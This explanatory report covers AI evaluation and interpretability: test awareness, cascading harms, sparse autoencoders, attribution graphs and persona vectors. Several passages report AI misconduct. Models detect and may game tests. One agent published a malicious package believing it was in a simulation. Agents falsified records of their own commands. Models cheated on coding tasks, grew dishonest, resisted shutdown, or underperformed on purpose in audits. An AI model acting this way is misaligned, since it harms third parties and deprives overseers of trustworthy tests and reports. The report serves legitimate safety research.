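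Giving a model tools widens the gap further, since a test of its written answers can't show whether it would issue refunds by mistake. Ten optional tools allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, before anyone varies the instructions or permissions, so the developer can't test them all. OpenAI's measurements after the Hugging Face attack suggest that a product's safeguards can make break-ins a hundred times rarer, so a customer who removes them could make break-ins a hundred times more common.

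### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange served a real task. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

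Across 12 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6 gave a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one about 89% of the time. The newest model from each of three large developers did better than that developer's older models. Li and colleagues did not give people the same task, so these figures don't show whether models now do better than human readers.

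All the models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more lifelike than those written by other models, which exposes a flaw in earlier measurements. The writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations, enough to change which model appears most aware.

Simulated safety tests are easier for models to spot. In an automated audit, one AI model invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools, while the tested model responds. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed the tested model an audit next to a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. To make the audits more realistic, they had the auditing model write four versions of each step. Copies of the tested model criticised these versions over two rounds and chose the most realistic one.

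| Model | Ordinary audit chosen as more realistic | Improved audit chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Random guessing would pick the audit half the time. The comparison may have made the audits too easy to identify, because the real conversations included 20 ordinary chats, which may have differed from the audits in subject as well as realism. Even so, the improved audits remained far from convincing.

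All these models were answering a direct question, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. Remarks in a model's chain of thought give a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it there. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite 2026 research in which some models expressed suspicion that they were being tested in 17% to 21% of audits.

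Such remarks can become much more common during training. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the document it published about the model's safety and abilities) reports an increase from 20% to 80%. They also cite research in which OpenAI's o3 began reasoning about tests during training meant only to improve its skills. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger open models detect tests better, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the activations of six models differ between test prompts and real ones.

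Counting the remarks requires a careful definition. The grading instructions in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) count a chain of thought only if it concludes that the user wants to test the model, not if it only guesses that the question comes from an exam or dataset.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A student who recognises an exam doesn't necessarily cheat in it. Suppose a model believes it is in a test in a share a of test runs and a share b of real ones. It fails at rate f₁ when it believes this and at rate f₂ when it doesn't. If nothing else differs between the test and real use, then

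failure rate in use − failure rate in test = (a − b) × (f₂ − f₁)

Suppose a model takes 80% of test runs and 10% of real runs to be tests (a and b), and fails in 1% of the runs it takes to be tests and 3% of the others (f₁ and f₂). It then fails in 1.4% of test runs and 2.8% of real ones. The difference disappears if the model can't tell tests from real use (a = b), or if it can but fails equally often either way (f₁ = f₂). Measurements like those in *EvalDetectBench* concern only a and b.

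The second bracket can also be negative, because a model may behave worse when it believes its actions have no real consequences. Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package after wrongly concluding that it was in a simulation. Such a model looks worse in tests than in use, but it is dangerous whenever it mistakes the real world for a test. Training it to detect tests less often would not remove that danger unless it also behaved well in the tests it detected.

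Researchers can estimate the second bracket by changing what the model believes and observing how its behaviour changes. One way is to alter the model's activations. According to Li and colleagues, several teams have found that this shifts safety-related behaviour, and Anthropic reports the same in its system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Another way is to make the test more lifelike. When Ahlqvist and colleagues did this, worrying behaviour increased in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but decreased in GPT-5.5.

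These results don't show that the first three models had been hiding something, because the improved audits were also longer, more gradual and less blatant. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests in the ordinary audits, which stated the harm openly, but went along with them when they were part of routine work. Much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour in the ordinary audits was drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the improved audits no longer contained the situations that provoked it. Because the content of the test changed along with its realism, the experiment can't separate their effects. Ahlqvist and colleagues write that current models rarely appear to game evaluations.

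A cleaner comparison would keep the request and the tools the same and change only the cues that identify a test, though it would still cover only the cues the researchers had thought of.

### Evaluations that stop at the user

Most evaluations don't trace a model's output to the third parties it affects. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) divides audits of language models into those that examine the model, usually its abilities on standard tests, and those that examine a finished application, mainly its outputs and users. Both kinds can miss a failure that arises between components, especially when different companies control the components and none can see the whole system.

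Neumann and Singh call this chain of interactions a *cascade*. In their example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's mental-health chatbot. The system retrieves his recent messages about deadlines and working late, and another company's software classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then responds as if to a crisis, and the system files a formal report about what was only a moment of stress, even though each component may have done roughly what its makers intended.

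Invented figures for the furniture company show why separate tests can mislead. Suppose its agent puts a stranger's address in one letter in 1,000, and a filter catches 90% of such letters. The company would expect one leak in 10,000 letters. But it has also added a translation tool for the 30% of customers who write in another language, and the filter catches only 20% of leaks in translated letters. The share of leaks that get through is then

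0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31

so the true rate is 3.1 in 10,000, about three times what the separate tests suggest.

A cascade test would track data through each connection, record how each component changes it, and repeat the run with different configurations. It would measure the combined effect and identify which component and which company contributed to it. Neumann and Singh propose this as a research programme and report no measurements. They focus more on who supplies which component than on people outside the system.

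To cover third parties, the test would have to track what happens after the letter is sent. The furniture company could fill a test database with fictional people and record how many of their addresses reach someone else, how long each leak goes unnoticed and how many leaks the company can still correct. For a false statement in a search summary, testers could ask people to choose a contractor with and without the summary and measure how much business the named firm loses. These tests would cost more than a benchmark and miss some harms, but they would at least measure effects that a firm like Wolf River Electric would consider damage.

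### Bringing tests closer to use

The most direct remedy is to build tests from real traffic. OpenAI researchers proposed a method in 2025 in which testers take a real conversation, delete the last reply and let the new model write another. This gives them real users' wording without exposing those users to the new model. However, the tests don't fully reproduce real use. Even when Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, traces of the original model still affected the scores. Old conversations also can't contain uses that nobody has tried yet.

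To test coding agents, Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the models inside software that programmers use, such as Claude Code. On coding tasks, the share of audits that Sonnet 4.6 rated as more realistic than real work rose from 9% to 21%, but for four other models it stayed at 3% or below. Combining the use of real software with the improved audits worked better than either method alone.

Running more tests does little to make up for a lack of realism. In *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, 6,234 American nurses and doctors took part in evaluating more than 307,000 calls with an AI agent that educates patients and follows up with them but does not diagnose them. Bhimani (2025) presents the method on behalf of the agent's developer, Hippocratic AI, in *A New Realm of AI Safety & Validation*.

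The calls were probably tests by clinicians rather than conversations with patients. *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which covers similar work, counts 500,000 test calls separately from 115 million live conversations. Clinicians are good at spotting bad advice, but a nurse playing a patient knows which symptoms to mention, and the participants in the Oxford trial often didn't. According to the 2026 paper, live calls exposed failures that had not appeared with prepared data, such as when the sound was poor or the language changed partway through. This is the developers' own account, but it is consistent with the Oxford trial.

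Staged release means giving a new system to a few users first. If the furniture company receives 100,000 messages a month, it could let the agent answer 1,000 of them while a clerk reads every reply before it goes out. If no leak occurred that month, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the leak rate at 0.3%, and this time the messages would come from real customers. The company could then let the agent answer 10,000 messages, and if there were still no leaks, the limit would fall to 0.03%. If the true rate were one leak in 10,000 messages, an immediate full release would cause about ten leaks in the first month. Staged release puts fewer people at risk while the company learns, but it is slow to reveal rare failures, and a single leak can still be a disaster.

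Monitoring can continue for as long as people use the system, but it remains uncommon in health care. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* reports that systematic reviews in the field consistently describe the lack of assessment after release as a critical gap. Monitoring also has to measure the right thing. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* uses clinicians' feedback on a live system to predict which answers they will reject. That suits a tool for clinicians, but it could miss the furniture company's leak, because the stranger whose address is leaked never sees the reply and can't reject it.

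Bengio and colleagues add that fixing a model after release disrupts the services that rely on it, and that current measures for this stage have limited effect. They find little evidence on how well risk management in general works in practice, partly because few companies report incidents.

Outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory can examine records that other outsiders never see. METR's investigators at OpenAI found that agents had falsified the record of their own commands, which OpenAI's report did not describe. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while gathering material for METR. These cases are good evidence that outside scrutiny helps find things a company has missed. But both inquiries followed a failure, and OpenAI set the scope of METR's work there. Permanent outside evaluators in a laboratory could look for problems before a release, provided they could choose their own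 questions and publish the answers.

### The comparison with medicines

Doctors prescribe some medicines, such as paracetamol, without fully knowing how they work. One might therefore ask why AI models need an explanation if a good trial is enough for a medicine. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers behind the Oxford trial, says that AI systems need rigorous tests with diverse, real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials (University of Oxford, 2026).

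People can rely on something they don't fully understand, as the objection says, but a drug trial's result carries over to later patients only under certain conditions. The manufacturer must keep making the same substance, and inspectors check that it does. Human biology changes little from one year to the next. The label specifies the dose and the purpose. Researchers assign patients at random and measure what happens to their health. Doctors keep reporting side effects after the trial, because trials are too small to reveal the rare ones and often leave out groups such as pregnant women.

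A general-purpose AI model meets few of the conditions that let a drug trial predict how the drug will work in use. Developers replace the model within months, and customers change its instructions and tools. People use it for purposes that no test covered, and some deliberately look for inputs that make it fail. Unlike a drug, a model may also detect that it is being tested.

Most evaluations of AI don't measure harm to third parties, however well researchers run them. Antibiotic trials that follow only the treated patients have the same limitation. Medicines mostly affect the person who takes them, and that person can refuse, but overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people.

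A company can provide some of the missing conditions. The furniture company could keep the model, its instructions and its tools unchanged, restrict the agent to questions about deliveries, and assign incoming messages at random to the agent or a clerk. After a few months, it could compare how often the agent and the clerk sent a customer a stranger's address. The result would be a fair guide to the following months, as long as customers kept writing about the same things and the developer didn't withdraw that version of the model.

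## What can researchers see inside a model?

Even after a change makes trial results out of date, an explanation of how the furniture company's agent works could still apply. *Interpretability* research looks for such explanations in a model's internal workings. Researchers can now find many individual concepts inside large models and trace some of the steps between a question and its answer. But each explanation covers only a small part of a model, and many that look convincing fail on new text.

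### Why the parameters explain so little

A language model computes in layers. For every token, each layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and passes an altered list to the next layer. Small units called *neurons* do much of this computation. Each neuron multiplies many activations by parameters, adds up the products and passes on a result. If every neuron stood for one concept, reading a model would be slow but straightforward, because researchers could look up the neuron for "private address" and see what it affects.

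Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, and most concepts involve many neurons. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) attributes this partly to *superposition*, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. For example, a hypothetical model with two neurons can represent three concepts.

| Concept in the message | First activation | Second activation |
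|---|---|---|
| Refund | 1 | 0 |
| Address | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Delivery | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a concept, a researcher multiplies each activation by that concept's number in the table, adds the two products and treats a negative total as zero. If a message concerns only a refund, the activations are 1 and 0, and the result is 1 for "refund" and 0 for the other two concepts, which is correct. If the message concerns a refund and an address, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and both concepts come out at 0.5, half of what they should be. If it concerns all three, their contributions to the activations cancel out, and every concept comes out at 0.

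Superposition therefore works well for concepts that seldom occur together, and most things people write about seldom do. But neither activation can be interpreted by itself. The first activation is positive for refunds and negative for addresses and deliveries, so a parameter that acts on it affects all three.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in small artificial models and showed that a model can also compute with concepts stored this way. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that similar small models tend to represent frequent concepts more strongly than rare ones. If large models behave the same way, the concepts behind rare failures may also be the hardest to find.

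### Looking for one concept with a probe

A *linear probe* tests whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. Suppose the furniture company wants to know whether its model registers that a message comes from someone other than the buyer. Researchers would collect messages from buyers and from other people, run the model on them and record the activations h₁ to hₙ at one layer. They would then choose weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b so that the formula

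P(not the buyer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b)))

gives high values for the other people's messages and low values for the buyers'. Finally, they would try the formula on new messages, because with thousands of weights it could fit the original ones by chance.

Probes take little compute and often work. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used them to estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Llama 2 models as they processed the places' names.

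However, a probe finds only what someone has thought to look for, and it may find information that the model never uses. The furniture company's model could register that the sender is a stranger, because strangers write more formally, without this affecting what it discloses. A probe would work equally well whether or not the information affected disclosure.

### Sorting activations with a sparse autoencoder

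A *sparse autoencoder* looks for concepts without a list of what to find. It is a second, separate network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations. It converts each set of activations into the strengths f₁, f₂ and so on of a large number of *features*, most of which should be zero at any time, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from those strengths. In the classic version, training minimises

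loss = Σⱼ (hⱼ − ĥⱼ)² + λ × Σᵢ fᵢ

where ĥ is the rebuilt version of h, and no strength can be negative. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises features for being active, and λ sets how heavily.

The three concepts above show why the second term is necessary. One unit of "refund" reconstructs the activations 1 and 0 perfectly, but so do two units of "refund" plus one each of "address" and "delivery". With λ = 0.1, the first reconstruction has a penalty of 0.1 and the second a penalty of 0.4, so training favours the simpler one. The penalty also introduces a small error, because the total loss is lowest at 0.95 units of "refund" instead of 1.

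Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and label it, or have a language model do so. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Labels can leave out a lot of detail. One feature that Lindsey and colleagues grouped under "Texas" responds to law and government in Texas.

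*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that larger autoencoders recover more and finer features, so the list of concepts depends partly on the autoencoder's size. It also depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. Two runs of one large autoencoder for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features. The classic type of autoencoder, which uses the penalty described above, was more stable than a popular newer type. A feature can still be useful if a second run doesn't find it, but these differences make it hard to argue that the list of features is the model's own set of concepts.

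### Changing a value and watching the output

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers run the model normally, run it again with one internal value switched off, strengthened or replaced, and compare the outputs.

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have memorised the answer or worked it out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers found features for Texas and replaced them with features for California, taken from a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas features influence the answer, and a probe alone could not have provided that evidence.

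Changing a model's features can show that they influence its answer, but not that they are the only influence. When a model named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues found connections that ran through Texas and others that went directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine reasoning with a shortcut. The changes can also be unrealistically large. To make the model give a synonym of "small" instead of an antonym, they had to set the synonym features to six times their strength in an ordinary question about synonyms. At such strengths, the model may be in a state it never reaches by itself.

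### Tracing the steps to an answer

An *attribution graph* is a diagram that shows which features contributed to one output and how they affected each other. To make one, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made up of 30 million features that are easier to label than neurons. The substitute's results differ from the original's, so they added terms to correct the difference for each prompt. They also copied the original model's *attention* patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.

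When the corrections and attention are held fixed, the contributions to each feature add up. A feature with a strength of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a later feature contributes 3 to it. The researchers calculated these contributions, removed the minor ones and grouped features with related meanings by hand. They then tested the resulting account by changing the features in the original model.

One graph traced how the model followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a rhyming line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. So a word the model has yet to write can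 shape the words before it, even though the model produces one token at a time. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their substitute may have missed some plans.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated the total at roughly 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When someone asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. A model's explanation of its own reasoning can therefore be plausible but wrong. If someone asked the furniture company's agent why it sent the woman's address, its answer might not be the real reason.

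Lindsey and colleagues also traced a possible mechanism for hallucination. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that represent being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. In one case the model named the wrong paper, apparently because it recognised the author's name but lacked information about the author's work. Kalai and colleagues' theory explains why training rewards guessing, and this finding suggests what determines when one model guesses. If the finding holds more widely, false statements may be especially likely about people and firms that are just well known enough for a model to recognise.

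The researchers estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even they explain only a small fraction of what the model does. Some steps in a graph may exist only in the substitute model, and the graph can't show how the model computed its attention patterns. One crucial interaction in the antonym example is missing from the graph because it worked through attention.

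Each graph also explains only one output. Lindsey and colleagues write that, when the method works, understanding the overall picture usually takes one to two hours, plus time for checks. At one hour each, explaining the furniture company's 100,000 monthly messages would take 100,000 hours.

### Concepts that a model can put into words

In a July 2026 Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues describe a way to read activations that takes much less compute. They measured which words a model's activations tend to make it say, either immediately or later. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated important tests on other Claude models.

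Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, uses a *Jacobian*, a table of how much each number at the end of a calculation changes when each number at an earlier stage changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

over 1,000 texts and many positions in each. Here h_ℓ stands for the activations at that layer and h_final for those at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. Multiplying a new set of activations by J_ℓ estimates its typical effect on the last layer, and the model's own final step turns this into a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate what the activations generally dispose the model to say from what it happens to say in one text.

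The lists often contain words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers replaced the part of the activations that corresponded to "spider" with an equal amount of "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

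The researchers also tested whether a single swap would change the answers to many kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China", for instance, should change the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps (40%) gave the right new answer, rising to 101 (53%) at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

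At any moment, only about 25 of these word patterns are clearly active, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the activations the *J-space*. To test how much it matters, they obtained representations of concepts without the lens, split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and swapped one part at a time.

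| | Naming an item, such as a sport | Answering two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of the representation inside the J-space | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Swaps that worked, inside part only | 59% | 61% |
| Swaps that worked, outside part only | 5% | 28% |

In the first column, a swap worked if the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers. In the second, the matching answer had to become the most likely one. When the researchers also stopped the part outside the J-space from feeding back into it, that part's success rates fell to zero in the first column and 6% in the second. The representations in the second column were simple probes, so most of what those probes picked up had little direct effect on the answer.

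Another experiment shows that a model can represent a concept without using it for a given task. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks.

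Gurnee and colleagues then switched off the ten strongest word patterns at each position, across different ranges of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Performance on school mathematics fell less when the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because it could store intermediate results in the text. Anthropic's public summary describes the model as having "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which is a sweeping description of such uneven results.

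Gurnee and colleagues conclude that language models have a small set of representations, the J-space, that the models can report, control to some extent and use for flexible reasoning, and that much more of the processing works without it. They compare the J-space to the *global workspace* from a neuroscience theory, a shared store that makes information available to many processes in the brain. They do not claim that a language model reproduces the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. They also warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour could bypass the J-space.

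The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, and a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. In roughly the first third of the layers, the results are mostly noise, and nobody knows whether this is a property of the model or a fault of the lens.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, commented on the study at Anthropic's invitation. They are well qualified because they helped develop the theory that inspired it, according to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and the study changed partly in response. This probably improved the study, but it isn't an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space*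 reproduces a small example on an open model. Outsiders can't repeat the main experiments on Claude because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's parameters.

### Models trained to be readable

Developers can try to train a less tangled model instead of untangling a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small models that write Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest parameters to zero, gradually increasing the share of zeros. In the sparsest models, about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and was less able to mix concepts.

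The researchers then looked for *circuits*, groups of connected parts that perform specific tasks. For each of 20 simple tasks, they deleted as much of the model as they could while it still performed the task well. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same average error. One circuit determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 parts and nine connections, and the researchers could explain all of them. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and a later step copies that information to the end of the text.

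Sparse models are easier to understand, but Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. On that estimate, a model that would normally cost $1 million to train would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Larger sparse models offer a better balance of ability and readability, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that greater size may lead to models that are both capable and readable. Gao and colleagues are more doubtful, writing that models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most advanced ones and that readability is hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Their view is more convincing at present, because sparse models need so much more computing power and the tests covered only simple tasks in small models.

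A sparse model might still help to explain an ordinary one. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model and a set of translators between its activations and those of an existing ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's activations that represent the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. A second test on a different task had a weaker effect.

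### How to check an explanation

People can easily find a plausible label for a feature or circuit, so they need ways to test it. An explanation should account for most of the computation it is meant to describe. Changing the parts it names should change the output as it predicts. The explanation should also hold on inputs other than those used to develop it.

Gao and colleagues tested their circuits in two ways. They first fixed everything outside a circuit at its average value, and the model could still do the task. They then fixed the circuit itself at its average values and left the rest alone, and performance collapsed. By this test, the circuit was both sufficient and necessary for the task. The researchers acknowledge that using average values is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require a stricter one. A stricter test might replace internal values with those from other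 inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, and check that the output stays the same.

The paper's best evidence comes from a circuit that decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and predicts two if the average is high enough. If this explanation is right, the model should fail on long lists, because two opening brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.02 over 100. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should also mislead it. Both predictions were correct, so the explanation revealed a failure that the original test examples did not contain. Long lists could also fool ordinary models of similar ability.

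Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, applied the same standards to single parameters on a large scale. They set one parameter to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model propose up to 100 short rules for when the parameter matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark". To score a rule, they left the parameter switched off except where the rule applied, and calculated

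recovery = 1 − (error with the rule − original error) / (error without the parameter − original error)

Suppose switching off the parameter raises the error by 0.010, and restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.002. The recovery is then 0.8. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also ran a second test, restoring the parameter only where the rule did not apply, which should help very little. A rule passed if recovery was at least 0.75 in the first test and at most 0.25 in the second. To exclude rules that were too vague, they rejected any that applied to more than half of the text.

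They then repeated the test on text they had not used to choose the rule. In the last column of the table, a rule had to pass reliably on average across ten batches of new text.

| Model | Parameters explained, same text | New text | Ten batches of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
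| Ordinary, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are based on samples of the nonzero parameters. For Pythia-70m, only about one in 30 of the rules that first seemed to work passed the strictest test. Choosing the best of 100 rules makes accidental matches likely, so anyone who used only the first column would have greatly overestimated how much they understood. The table also supports the claim that sparse training makes models easier to read, although most parameters remained unexplained even in the best case. A parameter without a short rule may still have a clear role in combination with others.

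The same checks would apply in the case of the leaked address. Suppose researchers found a feature in the furniture company's agent that seemed to represent "the sender is entitled to this information". They would need to show that the feature accounts for most of the agent's decisions to disclose an address, and that switching it off makes the agent withhold the address. They would also need to test the feature on messages unlike those in which they found it, including messages from relatives, tradesmen and people who write in another language.

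Such a feature may not exist. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. In that case, an explanation short enough for a person to follow would leave out part of what determines the output.

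## Does seeing inside a model help to predict or change its behaviour?

An explanation of a model's output can be useful even if it leaves out some of what determines that output. The value of looking inside a model depends on whether it helps people predict, find or correct failures better than simpler methods do, such as reading the training data, questioning the model or writing it a clearer instruction. In comparisons so far, internal methods have been good at recognising a known concept, but they have usually done worse than the alternatives at changing behaviour and finding hidden problems.

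### Forecasting a model's character from its training data

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic introduced *persona vectors*, which represent character traits such as sycophancy as directions in a model's activations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to compute one. Researchers record the activations while the model writes replies that show the trait and replies that don't, and subtract one average from the other:

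v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Suppose a model had only two activations. The first averages 3 in sycophantic replies and 1 in other replies, and the second averages 1 in both (invented figures). The vector is then (2, 0), where the 2 means that the first activation rises with sycophancy and the 0 means that the second stays the same on average.

The researchers forecast the effect of training data by calculating a "projection difference", which VentureBeat describes as a measure of how far the data will push a model towards a trait. It compares how far the training replies and the model's own replies lie along the vector. If the furniture company's old letters score 0.8 for sycophancy and its agent's replies score 0.3, the company should expect training on the letters to make the agent agree with customers more readily.

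VentureBeat calls the persona-vector measure highly predictive. According to The Decoder, it also picked out troublesome examples in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations. InfoQ (2025) reports that some of these examples looked harmless to people and that a language model checking the data had missed them, so the measure outperformed a simpler method there. But the comparison comes from the team that developed persona vectors, and the method can look only for traits that someone has already named.

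The vectors seem to reflect something lasting in a model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors computed early in pre-training could still steer the fully post-trained model.

Reading the data may predict behaviour better than the InfoQ report suggests. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to build 6,575 small datasets. Each looks like ordinary post-training data but causes one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. Machine-learning researchers who read examples from 64 of the datasets were right 63% of the time when predicting a behaviour the data would cause, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time.

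A developer's task is harder than choosing between two answers. Suppose a language model judged 100 possible side effects of a dataset, only one of them real, and had an 86% chance of being right about each. It would probably find the real one, but it would also raise about 14 false alarms. The collection would let researchers compare the two approaches fairly by checking whether persona vectors reveal the side effects that readers miss.

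Ye and colleagues also mention that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset about business skills. The data made the model more dishonest, which came to light after its release. Anthropic's researchers had introduced persona vectors the year before, so having such a method evidently does not ensure that a developer foresees a side effect.

### A warning before the tests showed anything

The most promising sign that internal measurements can reveal a problem before tests do comes from OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad examples of one narrow kind makes it behave maliciously in general. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after such training. They took 1,000 features that had become more active, strengthened each one in the original model and kept the ten that controlled misalignment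 most strongly.

The strongest of these, the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study's main comparison.

The team then trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. Misaligned answers appeared in the tests once bad examples made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. The toxic persona feature was already much more active with 5% bad examples, when no misaligned answers had yet appeared in the tests.

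This shows that a developer could have noticed a problem in the data before the usual test revealed it. It doesn't show that the models with 5% bad data would have misbehaved in use, though they might have. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues described earlier, mixing in good data could hide misalignment until a cue in the question brought it out. Testing the 5% models with such cues would help show whether the feature had detected a hidden failure or only a harmless trace of the data.

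In another case, the warning matched a real change in behaviour. The feature became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more deceptive. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, so the feature detected a change that this test missed, but a wider set of tests also detected it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, a language model could recognise it, and the training that caused it was short. When they ignored the test questions and ranked the features by activity on the training data alone, the toxic persona and three features for sarcasm were still among the top 100. Someone without hindsight would have had to pick them out of that list and then find a way to confirm they mattered.

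Other researchers have found similar features outside OpenAI's models. Vetter and colleagues got four open models to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time by strengthening a single feature. They also brought misaligned models almost back to their normal rates of misaligned answers.

### Searching for a hidden behaviour

In an auditing exercise, one team trains a model to have a secret flaw and other people try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit the way it earned its reward. It also cites another in which auditors who could only exchange messages with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

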